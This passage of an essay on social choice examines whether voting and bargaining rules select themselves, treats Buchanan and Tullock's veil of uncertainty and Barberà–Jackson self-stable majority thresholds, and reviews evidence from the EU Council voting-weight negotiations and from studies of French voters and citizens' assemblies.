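| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |
| 4 | a | b | c |

The family consists of the Borda rule, with voter 3 breaking ties, and a majority rule that selects an option no majority would replace with another. Both a and b qualify under the majority rule, and voter 1 breaks the tie when the number of options is odd, voter 2 when it is even. The Borda rule selects a, and with three options the majority rule selects b.

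If the list contains only these two rules, the voters split two against two. Voter 3 breaks the tie under the Borda rule and prefers b, so the Borda rule selects the majority rule. Voter 2 now breaks the tie under the majority rule and prefers a, so the majority rule selects the Borda rule. Neither rule selects itself, but each selects a rule in the family. Now suppose the majority rule is used to choose between itself and a dictatorship of voter 3, which selects c. The voters again split evenly, and voter 2, who breaks the tie, prefers c to b, so the majority rule selects the dictatorship.

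Şenocak proved that, apart from the empty family and the family of all neutral rules, a family passes for all rankings and all lists only if every member is dictatorial or anti-dictatorial. The proof uses some strange rules, including one that gives a voter her favourite when the number of options is odd and her least favourite when it is even. Şenocak acknowledges that no modern society would think of using them, so the objection to Koray's theorem applies here too.

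A weaker version of the test allows other members of the family to be added to the list, as many as are needed for the rule under test. *Selection closedness and scoring correspondences* (2024), which also contains the theorem about families, reports that a large class of scoring rules passes this version if they give strictly more points for each higher place. Families built on Pareto optimality or on majority winners fail it.

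The first five-voter example shows how much this helps. Suppose we add a third rule to Borda and plurality that, like Borda, selects y. The voters are indifferent between the new rule and Borda, so we may break the ties in Borda's favour. Voters 1, 2 and 3 then rank plurality first, Borda second and the new rule third, while voters 4 and 5 rank Borda first, the new rule second and plurality third. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, plurality gets 11, Borda 12 and the new rule 7. The Borda rule now selects itself, although no voter's preferences have changed.

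Şenocak's proof adds as many such duplicates as needed. Each one pushes the rivals further down the ballots of voters who already dislike them. Adding a near copy of a candidate to change an election result is a recognised form of manipulation, so passing the weak test is little reason to recommend a rule.

### One challenger at a time

Countries usually vote on a single proposed replacement for their electoral system. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman mention that Switzerland adopted proportional representation in 1918 with 66.8% of the vote, New Zealand adopted a mixed system in 1993 with 53.6%, and the United Kingdom kept first-past-the-post in 2011 with 67.9%. They call a neutral rule binary self-selective if it selects itself against any single neutral rival, however the voters rank the options.

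Hermida-Rivera and Kerman proved that this binary test is equivalent to facing every possible list, although it looks easier. A single rival can reduce the options to F's choice and any one other, so F must satisfy independence to pass. Given independence, if F lost to some rule G in a longer list, it would also lose to G alone. The only neutral and unanimous rules that pass the binary test for all rankings are therefore dictatorships.

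*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* also contains a more encouraging theorem, which applies when there is always an option that a strict majority prefers to each of the others. The rule that selects this option is then the only binary self-selective rule among those that are neutral, unanimous and anonymous (ignoring who cast which ballot). It is self-selective because a majority prefers its choice to any different choice by a rival rule, and so prefers the rule itself to the rival. In the first table, the rule selects P2. The second table has a majority cycle, so the theorem doesn't apply.

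Neutrality is also open to question in votes on constitutions, since a two-thirds requirement favours the status quo by design. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) drops neutrality and asks which rules would survive a motion to replace them if the motion had to pass under the existing rule. The voters in his model don't know which decisions are coming, and they prefer the rule that is more likely to produce the decisions they want. Barberà and Jackson start from the same point in their work on self-stable majority rules, but they consider only rules that treat all voters alike.

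Gafni doesn't require equal treatment, and most of his results are bleak. In one setting, each voter is equally likely to favour or oppose any future motion, independently of the others, and indifferent voters may vote either way. If extra support must never hurt a motion and unanimous votes must prevail, only dictatorships are sure to survive. In another setting, indifferent voters support the existing rule, which has to survive whatever beliefs the voters share about the future. The weighted majority rules that survive are those under which every successful motion has one or two supporters who could have passed it without the others. Relaxing neutrality therefore admits some rules that aren't dictatorships, but these still leave decisions to very few people.

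### Why the test does not decide among the three rules

The utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules all pass a version of the test that uses utilities instead of rankings. Each rule scores every option by the sum, product or minimum of the parties' utilities, respectively, and selects the option with the highest score.

Let W be any fixed function of this kind, and suppose that F selects x from the set X because no option in X has a higher score. Now F has to choose from a list of rules that includes F. Every rule on the list selects something from X, so choosing a rule amounts to choosing from a shortlist S of options in X, and x is on that shortlist. In symbols,

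if W(x) ≥ W(y) for every y in X, and S is a part of X that contains x, then W(x) ≥ W(y) for every y in S.

F therefore selects x again, and so selects itself. The only exception is a tie, when another rule on the list also selects x or selects an option with the same score. Koray and Slinko connect self-selectivity to an axiom of Arrow's, which Arrow proved equivalent to choosing by a social welfare function, so it isn't surprising that rules of this kind are self-selective.

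In the first table, the three rules choose P1, P2 and P3, which are all the available policies. When each rule is then used to choose among the rules, it repeats its original choice and so selects itself. If A proposes letting the utilitarian rule choose the rule, the others will recognise this as another way of proposing P1. Choosing a rule for choosing the rule gives the same three answers.

This doesn't contradict Koray's theorem, because his rules use only rankings, which contain neither a utility scale nor a disagreement point. The parties therefore avoid his result only by relying on the scales and benchmarks they were already arguing about. The test doesn't settle those arguments either. For example, a utilitarian rule that counts C's utility ten times selects P3 and then itself, and the unweighted rule selects P1 and then itself.

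The test is also much too easy to pass in this form. The proof works for any fixed W, however perverse. A rule that selects the option with the smallest sum would select P3 from the first table and, barring ties, would select itself from any list of rules.

B might point out that the Nash rule scores second-highest under both the utilitarian rule and maximin, so it ranks first or second under all three rules. This is a reasonable argument for a compromise, but it depends on which rules are on the panel. If the panel were the utilitarian rule, maximin and the rule that minimises the sum, maximin would rank first under two of the three. A, B and C would have to agree on the panel, and they can all work out what each panel would give them.

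### A rule that fails

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, named after the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, measures each party's utility as a share of the best it could attain. It selects the option that makes the smallest of these shares as large as possible. This is the same as applying maximin on the scale that B would recommend, with each party's disagreement point at 0 and its favourite policy at 1, so the rule selects P2 in the first table.

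The rule can select a rival over itself. Suppose two parties choose among four options, without lotteries, and each gets zero if they disagree.

| Option | Smallest share, all four options available | Smallest share, only the two middle options available |
|---|---|---|
| (16, 0) | 0 | |
| (9, 4) | **0.5** | 0.57 |
| (6, 7) | 0.375 | **0.67** |
| (0, 8) | 0 | |

With all four options available, the best attainable utilities are 16 and 8. The parties get 9/16 and 4/8 of these from (9, 4), and 6/16 and 7/8 from (6, 7), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects (9, 4). Maximin selects (6, 7).

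If the parties then use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to choose between itself and maximin, the shortlist contains only (9, 4) and (6, 7). The best attainable utilities fall to 9 and 7. The smallest share is now 4/7 for (9, 4) and 6/9 for (6, 7), so the rule selects maximin.

The change occurs because the first party's best attainable utility drops from 16 to 9 when (16, 0) is missing. A utility of 6 is then two-thirds of the best possible instead of three-eighths. The second party's best falls only from 8 to 7.

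The first party can repair this by adding the utilitarian rule to the list. That rule selects (16, 0), which has no chance of winning but raises the first party's best attainable utility back to 16. The smallest share is then 0 for (16, 0), 9/16 for (9, 4) and 6/16 for (6, 7), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects itself and the first party gets 9 instead of 6.

Supporters of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can reasonably reply that the best attainable utilities should come from the options the parties have, regardless of which rules are on the list. If the parties keep these benchmarks at 16 and 8, the smaller of the two parties' shares of their benchmarks is 0.5 for (9, 4) and 0.375 for (6, 7), so the rule selects itself. With fixed benchmarks it maximises a fixed function, so it passes for the same reason as the other three.

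The Nash rule needs a similar precaution. In the first table it selects itself as long as the disagreement point stays at zero. Suppose instead that the parties will use maximin if they fail to agree on a rule, so that each gets 4. The disagreement point is then 4 each when they bargain over rules, but still zero when they bargain over policies. C would be worse off under either P1 or P2 than under the maximin default, so the Nash rule would have to select maximin.

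## Uncertainty about the future as a ground for agreement

Applying the rules to the choice among them left A, B and C with their original dispute, because each party could still work out what every rule would give it. Constitutional economists, who study how people choose the rules for later decisions, look for agreement in cases where this is hard to work out. A rule that will govern many decisions, most of them still unknown, will sometimes help each person and sometimes hurt them. If people can't tell how often they will be on the winning side, each has a self-interested reason to choose the rule that works best overall. The economists call this inability to predict one's own position the veil of uncertainty.

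The idea goes back to James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent*. Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962) describes a person deciding how many members of a group must agree before the group acts. The person weighs the harm that other people's decisions may do against the effort of reaching agreement. The harm falls as more people have to agree and disappears under unanimity. The effort rises steeply near unanimity, because every voter can then hold out for a larger share of the gains. The person chooses the number that minimizes the sum of the two.

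How many people should have to agree to a decision depends on its subject. If any resident of a town could order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense, residents would order too many, so the town should require some agreement before it spends. When a group could take away somebody's property, Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on something close to unanimity. For ordinary public services they expect people to accept a smaller share, and see no reason for it to be exactly half.

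Buchanan and Tullock argue that different people could agree on a rule because, at this stage, nobody can predict whether they will be in the winning or the losing coalition on any particular issue. To support this, they list the conditions that would have to hold for someone to back a rule that serves their own faction. The person must be able to predict which issues will come up and how the most efficient general rule would settle some of them. They must also expect to dislike those results and know of another rule that would give better ones. Their gain on those issues must exceed their losses on all the others. Finally, everybody else must agree to the partisan rule.

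Buchanan and Tullock concede that people often meet the first four conditions, and they rely on the last two. The three-party example shows that these two have different effects. When there is only one decision, A easily meets every condition except the last. It gains 4 points if the utilitarian rule replaces the Nash rule, and it has no other issues on which to lose. Only the need for general agreement stops A, and this also stops B and C from getting the rules they want. Unanimity can therefore keep out a partisan rule without producing an impartial one. To agree on an impartial rule, the parties must expect enough other decisions to outweigh what they know about the first.

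Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, say the uncertainty arises because rules are general and long-lasting. A dairy farmer will almost surely oppose a cut in milk price supports, but might favour a rule against political interference with any price, because its effect on the farmer's wealth is much harder to calculate. A balanced-budget rule would mean little if it applied for only one year. According to a post on Econlib, Buchanan's standard example was liability for accidents. People know a great deal about themselves, but they don't know whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so he thought they could come close to unanimous agreement on who should pay.

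### Real and imagined ignorance

Harsanyi's chooser and Rawls's parties forget who they are as part of a thought experiment. Brennan and Buchanan mention the objection that real people, who know who they are, may be unable to reason this way. Under Brennan and Buchanan's own veil, people don't have to. They choose with all the knowledge they have, and what they don't know depends partly on the rule they are discussing. The more general and permanent the rule, the closer their position is to that of Rawls's parties.

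The same feature limits the argument, because anyone can imagine being ignorant, but people are actually uncertain only about what they cannot predict. Economists distinguish three stages at which people may choose a rule, according to what they know.

| Stage | What each party knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Neither its own type nor the issues | Harsanyi's chooser |
| Interim | Its own type, meaning its general leanings, but not the issues | Legislators at the start of a term |
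| Ex post | The issues and what each result is worth to it | A, B and C reading the first table |

Buchanan and Tullock's argument requires people choosing a constitution to be close to the ex ante stage. In practice, most are at the interim stage. They don't know which issues will come up, but they know whether they are rich or poor and whether they usually want change.

### How many later decisions it takes

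Suppose that A, B and C choose one rule for a series of decisions, each offering the same three policies as the first table. In the first decision, the parties know that each has the column with its own name. In each of k later decisions, a fair draw assigns the columns. Each party cares only about its expected total points and weights later points the same as earlier ones.

A party that doesn't know its place, like Harsanyi's chooser, expects 5 points from a decision under the utilitarian rule, about 4.67 under the Nash rule and 4 under maximin. Adding the first decision gives these totals.

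| Party | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 5k | 6 + 4.67k | 4 + 4k |
| B | 4 + 5k | 5 + 4.67k | 4 + 4k |
| C | 1 + 5k | 3 + 4.67k | 4 + 4k |

A ranks the utilitarian rule first whatever the number of later decisions, k. Compared with the Nash rule, the utilitarian rule gives B 1 point less in the first decision but a third of a point more in each later one, so B ranks it first once k exceeds 3. C ranks maximin first if k is 0 or 1 and the Nash rule first if k is between 2 and 5. It is indifferent between the Nash and utilitarian rules if k is 6, and ranks the utilitarian rule first if k is larger. All three parties therefore agree on the utilitarian rule when k is at least 7.

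This is the constitutional economists' result, reached by selfish parties who know exactly where they stand today. B and C accept the rule that A wanted from the start rather than a compromise, because a party that is equally likely to hold any place, and doesn't mind risk, wants the largest average.

The number seven also depends on treating all decisions as equally important. If the first decision matters ten times as much as each later one, C needs more than 60 later decisions. If the decisions go on forever, but each counts for only 80% as much as the one before, all the later decisions together count only as much as four decisions weighted like the first, which is enough to persuade B but not C.

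The parties could agree that the rule will take effect only after the first decision. All three would then rank the utilitarian rule first, however few later decisions there were. They would still have to settle the first decision in some other way, and they would still want different rules for it.

### Places that persist

If C always holds C's place, the later decisions don't help. C gets 1 point each time under the utilitarian rule, 3 under the Nash rule and 4 under maximin, so its ranking never changes. Between a fair draw and a permanent place, the result depends on how often C expects to come last. Let r be the probability that C holds C's place in a later decision, with equal chances of the other two. C then expects

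- 7 − 6r from the utilitarian rule,
- 5.5 − 2.5r from the Nash rule,
- 4 from maximin.

In a fair draw r is one third, and C needs more than six later decisions before it ranks the utilitarian rule first. At 40% it needs more than 20. Above three sevenths, or about 43%, no number of decisions is enough, and C prefers the Nash rule in the long run. Above 60% it prefers maximin. C can therefore reject the rule that the others favour even if it isn't always last, as long as it expects the bottom place somewhat more often than a third of the time.

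Buchanan and Tullock wrote that their analysis has little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion if the divisions produce predictable coalitions and one of these has a clear advantage when the constitution is written. On purely economic grounds, they said, a dominant group would never choose rules that gave the others an equal part in government. But they warned against overstating this, since coalitions tend not to last if people can move between groups. The example suggests that some mobility may not be enough for agreement, since at r = 50% C leaves the bottom place half the time and still prefers the Nash rule.

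A longer horizon might help the parties agree. Writing about veils of ignorance in constitutions, Vermeule (2001) considers people whose decision will mainly affect their descendants. Over a long enough period, they may be unable to tell whose interests they would be favouring, even if they wanted to favour their own family. This may be the best case for the veil of uncertainty. However, people usually care most about decisions whose results they can predict and least about those with the most distant effects.

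Generality can also be harder to achieve than it looks. In *The limits of generality for constitutional design*, Young (2023) criticises Buchanan for moving too quickly from the ideal of non-discriminatory politics to the text of a constitution, and doubts that simply writing the ideal into the text would have the desired effect. If C suspects that the others will apply a general rule selectively, it should raise its estimate of r.

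### One decision with uncertain places

The parties may also be unsure of their places in a single decision. Suppose a party will hold A's place with probability p and C's place otherwise. It expects 1 + 9p from the utilitarian rule, 3 + 3p from the Nash rule and 4 from maximin. At p = 1/3 it expects 4 from each rule, so it doesn't care which one the group uses. Above 1/3 it ranks the rules as A does, and below 1/3 it ranks them as C does.

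Very little information is therefore enough to end the party's neutrality. At p = 0.35 it expects 4.15, 4.05 and 4, and at p = 0.3 it expects 3.7, 3.9 and 4. Its preferences are weak in both cases, but the second ranking reverses the first.

Suppose that two parties will take A's and C's places, one each. If each has an even chance of either place, both expect 5.5 from the utilitarian rule, 4.5 from the Nash rule and 4 from maximin, so both support the utilitarian rule. If a forecast that is right seven times out of ten then predicts which party will get C's place, that party's chance of getting A's place falls to 0.3. Its ranking reverses, with maximin first and the utilitarian rule last. The other party's chance of getting A's place rises to 0.7, and it still prefers the utilitarian rule. The two agree on that rule only while each has more than a one-in-three chance of getting A's place.

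The forecast does reduce how much the parties have at stake. With p at 0.3, the unlucky party loses only 0.3 of a point if it accepts the utilitarian rule instead of maximin, whereas C, which is certain of its place, loses 3. Uncertainty can make a dispute over rules easier to settle even when it doesn't change which rule each side wants.

### Voters who know their own leanings

Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied the interim stage more generally. In the model of Barberà and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, a group will vote on whether to keep the status quo or change it. A voting rule is a number s, the votes needed for change. Voters don't know what the proposal will be. Each voter i knows only the probability pᵢ of favouring it, and everyone's probability is independent of the others'. A voter gets 1 if the result matches their wishes and 0 if it doesn't. The value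 of rule s to voter i is therefore the chance of getting their way:

Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × Pr(at least s − 1 of the others favour change) + (1 − pᵢ) × Pr(at most s − 1 of the others favour change).

A voter's favourite threshold is the smallest number of supporters for which that voter is more likely than not to be among them. Barberà and Jackson give an example with ten voters, six of whom favour change with probability 0.99 and four with probability 0.01. If exactly three people favour change, they almost certainly come from the six, so each of the six has slightly less than an even chance of being one of them. If exactly four people favour it, the chance is nearly two thirds. The six therefore want a threshold of four. By the same reasoning, the other four voters want a threshold of eight.

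Preferences over thresholds are always single-peaked in this model. Voters who are more likely to want change never have a higher preferred threshold than those who are less likely to want it. Both patterns come entirely from voters' leanings, since nobody knows anything about the issues.

A voting rule is self-stable if it would not be voted out under its own procedure. In the example, thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable because the six reformers who would like to lower them are too few to do it. A threshold of six, a simple majority, is not self-stable because the six can vote to lower it to four. Four isn't self-stable either, because the other four voters can then vote to raise it again.

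If all voters have the same probability of favouring change, they all want simple majority rule, even if each favours change only one time in a hundred. However the group divides, each voter is more likely to be in the larger part than in the smaller, so each wants the larger part to win. This result supports Buchanan and Tullock, because uncertainty about the issues leads self-interested voters to the same rule. But it requires voters to be equally likely to favour change. In Barberà and Jackson's account, a voter who seldom wants change may still prefer a low threshold if everyone else wants change even less often.

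Barberà and Jackson, unlike Buchanan and Tullock, single out simple majority because it satisfies the most wishes in total, whatever the voters' leanings. This result follows from their assumption that winning is worth the same to every voter on every issue. Buchanan and Tullock were thinking partly of decisions that could ruin somebody, for which a voter might sensibly require much more than half the votes.

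### Societies without a stable rule

In some societies no threshold is self-stable. In Barberà and Jackson's example, three of five voters favour change with probability 1/2, one with probability 3/8 and one with probability 3/16. Their favourite thresholds are 2, 3 and 4 respectively. Everyone wants to raise a threshold of 1 and lower a threshold of 5. Four voters would lower a threshold of 4 to 3. The first three voters would lower it from 3 to 2, and the other two would then raise it back to 3. The threshold keeps moving between 2 and 3, much as Riker expected of rules in general.

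The voters' incentives to keep changing the rule are very unequal. By the formula above, the three voters who lower the threshold from three to two improve their chances of getting their way by only one in 512, while the fourth voter's chances improve by about one in nine when the threshold goes back up. If changing the rule were even slightly burdensome, the three voters would leave simple majority alone. Barberà and Jackson show that the problem survives small changes in the probabilities, but it may still be too small in practice for anyone to act on.

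They also show that fewer than half of all possible societies lack a self-stable rule. The proof reverses the voters' leanings, so that someone who favours change with probability 0.2 favours it with probability 0.8 instead. If the original society has no self-stable rule, the reversed society does. A self-stable rule always exists if there are only two types of voter, or if the society rules out thresholds below simple majority.

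A different rule for amendments solves the problem in every society. Barberà and Jackson describe a constitution as a pair of thresholds, one for ordinary business and one for changing that threshold. Simple majority for ordinary business with unanimity for amendments is always self-stable, because some voter always wants a threshold at least as high as simple majority and some voter always wants one at least as low. The more familiar pair, simple majority and two thirds, is not always self-stable. In a society of 16 voters where 11 favour change with probability 0.99 and 5 with probability 0.01, the 11 would vote to lower the ordinary threshold from nine to six, and a two-thirds majority requires exactly 11 votes.

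California had a pair of voting rules that was almost certain not to last. Until 2000, school bond measures needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. Proposition 39 passed with 53.4% of the vote and lowered the requirement to 55%.

A rule can be stable without everyone agreeing to it. Under a constitution that required unanimity for amendments, the 11 reformers would still want a lower threshold, but a single objection would block the change. Barberà and Jackson set out only to explain which rules last, and say that they are not ranking constitutions or explaining how societies first choose them.

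Waiting until voters know their preferences would not reopen the choice of rule either. If enough voters favour a change to pass it, they are content with the rule. If too few favour it, they would like a lower threshold but don't have the votes to get one. In this model, any dispute over the rule must therefore happen while voters know their leanings but not the issues, which is also when Buchanan and Tullock hoped for agreement.

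### Rules that last while positions move

A rule that the parties accept today must also survive later changes in their positions. Lagunoff (2008), in *Dynamic Stability and Reform of Political Institutions*, studies this with a model in which the rule in force in each period selects both a policy and the rule for the next period. He calls a rule stable if it keeps selecting itself.

His main example compares majority voting with voting in proportion to wealth, in a society that taxes wealth to pay for a lasting public good such as literacy. Richer citizens want lower taxes. Under either system, a pivotal citizen's preferred tax rate wins. If the distribution of wealth never changes, the same person remains pivotal and has no reason to hand the decision to somebody with different wishes, so both systems are stable.

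Suppose richer citizens' wealth grows faster. Under majority voting, the pivotal citizen is the one in the middle of the wealth ranking, and the same person stays pivotal because the ranking doesn't change. Under wealth-weighted voting, the pivotal position moves towards the rich, and in one case the richest citizen ends up with more than half of all the wealth. If wealth is fairly equal at first, so that the middle citizen is pivotal under both systems, that citizen foresees losing power under wealth-weighted voting and adopts majority voting while still pivotal.

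Lagunoff gives the example of Prussia, which from 1849 divided its voters into three classes that each paid a third of the taxes and had equal weight in voting. The richest class contained 3.5% of the population and the next contained 10–12%. He links the later move to majority rule with the rapid growth of the late nineteenth century. Others explain such reforms by the fear of revolt. Lagunoff argues that this is a case of the same general problem, but cautions that describing it in his terms may not always be useful.

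The general condition is dynamic consistency. Roughly, a rule is dynamically consistent if the future rule that is best by its standard today would still be best by that standard tomorrow. Lagunoff proves that every dynamically consistent rule is stable if ties favour the existing rule. Conversely, whatever a stable rule would choose today must still be among its best choices tomorrow.

The condition matters for the agreement that A, B and C reached for seven or more later decisions. They chose the utilitarian rule before they knew their places, but they will know them when each decision arrives, and whoever holds C's place would then like an exception. If the parties also use the utilitarian rule to decide on exceptions, they will never grant one, since P1 always has the largest sum. If a majority can grant exceptions, it will do so every time, because the holders of B's and C's places both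 prefer P2. Each party then averages about 4.67 instead of 5, so the power to make exceptions leaves all three worse off.

Members of the majority might hold back if they expected a single exception to end the agreement. The holder of B's place would gain 1 point now and lose a third of a point in every later decision, so it would refuse an exception as long as more than three decisions remained. But if everyone knows which decision is the last, the majority will choose P2 in that decision whatever has happened before. It then has nothing to lose by choosing P2 in the decision before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier decision. A lasting agreement therefore needs either an indefinite number of future decisions or a rule that requires more than a simple majority for exceptions.

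### Attitudes to risk

All these calculations assume that the parties don't mind risk. The assumption is harmless if the points measure utility in the economists' sense, which already includes a person's attitude to gambles. But parties usually know their payoffs as amounts of money or computing time, so suppose the points measure those amounts.

A party that has an equal chance of each place and cares only about the average amount will choose P1, as before. A more cautious party might value each doubling of the amount equally, and so judge policies by the average logarithm of the amounts. The policy with the largest average logarithm also has the largest product of amounts, so this party will choose P2, the policy the Nash rule selects. A far more cautious party will choose P3, which gives 4 for certain. The three rules correspond to three attitudes to risk, so parties that know equally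 little about their places can still disagree about the rule.

The constitutional economists are inconsistent about what attitude to risk to expect from uncertain people. Buchanan and Tullock assume that people maximise their utility over a series of decisions in which their preferences are distributed more or less at random, which suggests that they care about average results. Brennan and Buchanan, however, say that uncertain people will concentrate on avoiding disaster. They imagine a rule that picks one citizen at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Almost everyone would reject this rule, even though everyone has the same chance of being picked.

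A long series of independent decisions reduces the difference if parties can save gains from good rounds for bad ones. Over a hundred decisions with randomly assigned places, the utilitarian rule gives a party 500 points on average. With luck so bad that it strikes only one party in forty, a party gets about 425 under the utilitarian rule and 442 under the Nash rule, compared with exactly 400 under maximin. But over a thousand decisions, the same degree of bad luck leaves a party with about 4,760 under the utilitarian rule and 4,590 under the Nash rule. A long series does not help a party that could not get through a single round with 1 point.

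### Interests and theories

People may disagree about a rule because they have different interests or because they have different theories about how the rule will work. Vanberg and Buchanan (1989), in *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, argue that economists usually combine the two in the single idea of a preference. Separating them allows two views of political agreement to complement each other, since the social contract view is mainly about interests and the view of agreement as the result of a dialogue is mainly about theories.

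Buchanan and Tullock had already relied on something like this distinction. They accepted that people would estimate a rule's costs to them differently, but called these differences conflicts of opinion, which discussion could resolve. Their argument requires that the veil has already aligned people's interests, so that only their theories differ.

In the three-party example, the most important theory is the estimate of r, the probability that C will hold the bottom place in a later decision. If A says that places will rotate fairly and C expects to come last half the time, they disagree about a fact, and the record of similar decisions could help settle it. But the value of r also determines C's interest. C should want the utilitarian rule if r is one third and there are more than six later decisions, but not if r is one half.

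If A and B are equally likely to get each place that C leaves open, the utilitarian rule is best for A whether r is one third or one half. A therefore has a reason to predict fair rotation even if it doesn't expect any. C would lose by accepting an estimate of r that is too high or too low, so it has more reason than A to want an accurate one, and little reason to rely on A's.

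## Whether people choose rules by their foreseen results

A, B and C have mostly foreseen how each rule would affect them and chosen which to support on that basis. Riker's argument assumes that real people and governments do much the same. Researchers have tested both parts of this assumption with evidence from treaty negotiations, surveys and experiments.

People who choose a rule for its results have outcome-induced preferences, but these aren't always selfish. One person may favour a voting rule out of self-interest, because it will elect their candidate, while another may favour it because it will spread money more evenly among everybody.

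### Parties and governments

Most research on how countries get their electoral systems starts from the interests of parties. In Kenneth Benoit's *Models of Electoral System Change* (2004), a system changes when parties with enough power to change it each expect to win more seats under the alternative. Carles Boix's *Setting the Rules of the Game* (1999) uses similar reasoning to explain why many European governments adopted proportional representation in the early twentieth century. They tended to do so where socialist parties were growing and the older parties were too evenly matched for their voters to unite behind one of them. Bol, Blais and colleagues' *People's Favorite Electoral Rule Behind the Veil of Ignorance* summarises the literature as showing that parties and voters tend to favour the electoral rule that serves them best.

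Politicians' values also matter. *Citizens' preferences about voting rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2015) describes a survey of candidates and members of parliament in Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Whether they had just won or lost was a key predictor of their views on electoral reform, but those on the right supported the existing system more, even after allowing for this.

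The European Union's dispute over voting weights is a good test because governments knew the numbers and defended their formulas in public. National ministers vote on EU laws in the Council. In the 1990s Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom had ten votes each, although Germany had gained some 16 million people through reunification. At the Nice summit in December 2000, Germany wanted more votes than France, and President Jacques Chirac refused.

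The Treaty of Nice gave each of the four largest states 29 votes. Spain and Poland, which was about to join, each got 27 despite having roughly half of Germany's population. In a union of 27 members, a law would need 255 of the 345 votes and the support of a majority of states. As a smaller concession to Germany, any member could insist that the states in favour represent at least 62% of the Union's people.

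In 2003 a convention chaired by the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed to abolish the weights. A law would pass if at least half the states supported it and together contained at least 60% of the population. Germany and France backed this "double majority". Spain and Poland would have lost most, because they were mid-sized, and counting people favoured larger states while counting states favoured smaller ones. Polish supporters of the old weights adopted the slogan "Nice or death", and a summit in December 2003 broke up without agreement.

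Spain gave way after its Socialist party won the March 2004 election. The formula's effect on Spain's voting power had not changed, but the new government cared more about good relations with France and Germany. That June the governments agreed that passing a law would require the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population, and that blocking one would take at least four states. French and Dutch voters then rejected the constitutional treaty that contained the formula, so the governments had to negotiate again in 2007.

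This time Poland proposed weights proportional to the square root of each country's population. The idea came from the British scientist Lionel Penrose, who argued in 1946 that a voter's chance of deciding a national vote falls with the square root of the number of voters. So if a country's influence in the Council rises with the square root of its population, every citizen has the same indirect influence. The argument assumes that people vote independently, as if by tossing coins. Academics from several countries had recommended such a rule in 2004.

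The table compares the three formulas, using populations of about 82 million for Germany, 63 million for France, 44 million for Spain and 38 million for Poland. Germany's weight is set at 100 in each row.

| Formula | France | Spain | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes under the Treaty of Nice | 100 | 93 | 93 |
| Square root of population | 88 | 73 | 68 |
| Population | 77 | 54 | 46 |

Poland first defended the formula in the top row and then the one in the middle. Its prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, also argued that the country would have had 66 million people but for the Second World War. That larger population would have raised Poland's weight under a population formula too. France gave up its equality with Germany but gained much relative to Spain and Poland.

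The governments kept the double majority in the Treaty of Lisbon but delayed it until November 2014. Until March 2017, any member could still ask for a vote under the Nice weights. Populations change slowly, so governments could still largely foresee who would gain, but the delay let Poland keep its advantage for longer.

Each formula rested on a serious principle, whether equality among states, equality among citizens or Penrose's equal influence. Poland may have sincerely believed Penrose's argument, but it adopted it only when it could no longer keep a formula that suited it better. Spain is the exception to the view that states seek only voting power, since it accepted a worse formula in return for something other than votes.

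### Voters judging electoral systems

Ordinary voters have less at stake than governments and less information about what a rule will do. In the three weeks before the first round of the 2012 French presidential election, Blais and colleagues asked visitors to a website to read about four voting systems, vote for the real candidates under each, and then say which system they liked most. The researchers published the results only after the election.

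The official system has two rounds, with a run-off between the two leading candidates. In the one-round system, whoever gets the most votes wins. Under the alternative vote, voters rank the candidates, and officials eliminate the weakest candidates one at a time and transfer their votes. Under approval voting, people vote for as many candidates as they like. Of the 5,154 participants in the main analysis, weighted to match the official first-round result, 41% preferred the alternative vote, 27% approval voting, 24% the official system and 8% the one-round system.

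The official system favoured the Socialist François Hollande and the conservative Nicolas Sarkozy, the only two candidates with a realistic chance of winning. It was the preferred system of 41% of Sarkozy's supporters and 28% of Hollande's, but only 9% of the centrist François Bayrou's and 3% of the Green candidate's. After adjustment for age, education and other factors, supporters of the two front-runners were about 20 percentage points more likely than other participants to prefer the official system. Participants with right-wing views were about 10 points more likely to prefer it. Those who voted for someone other than their favourite candidate under that system were about 6 points less likely to prefer it, but this effect disappeared in one version of the analysis.

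Self-interest also leaves much unexplained, since nearly two thirds of the people whom the official system served best preferred another one. In the two groups combined, about 35% of the front-runners' supporters preferred the official system, compared with 12% of the other participants.

They may not have thought they were giving anything up, because Hollande won under all four systems in the experiment. A participant who foresaw this and cared only about the winner would have been indifferent among them. But the systems did change the candidates' chances. Bayrou got 9% of the first-round vote under the official system, but 41% of participants approved of him, which put him second to Hollande's 46%. His supporters should therefore have favoured approval voting. Only 32% did, while 54% chose the alternative vote, which eliminated him in the experiment.

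According to *Citizens' Preferences about Voting Rules*, self-interest predicts support for the familiar system but does not predict people's choices among unfamiliar ones. Participants were disproportionately educated and left-wing, and after weighting, 113 supporters of the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen represent 14% of the sample. Participants had chosen to spend about twenty minutes on voting rules, so the general public is unlikely to have better foresight.

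People can act on their interest when a reform's effect is simpler. In 2004 Colorado voted on whether to divide its presidential electors in proportion to the popular vote instead of giving them all to the winner. Blais and colleagues summarise a study of public opinion on this reform, which found much more support among people whose party was likely to lose their state. They also report a study of four other American reforms, in which electoral losers did not consistently favour change more than winners did.

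Citizens' assemblies provide the strongest evidence that people choose rules on principle. British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands each selected citizens at random and gave them almost a year to study electoral systems and recommend one. Researchers found that members judged each system by how well it served the democratic principles they considered most important, and partisanship seemed to have no effect. These members still chose by results, since they asked what each system would do for representation. But they were choosing a rule for many future elections and had little personal stake in the next one, which is close to the situation Buchanan and Tullock described.

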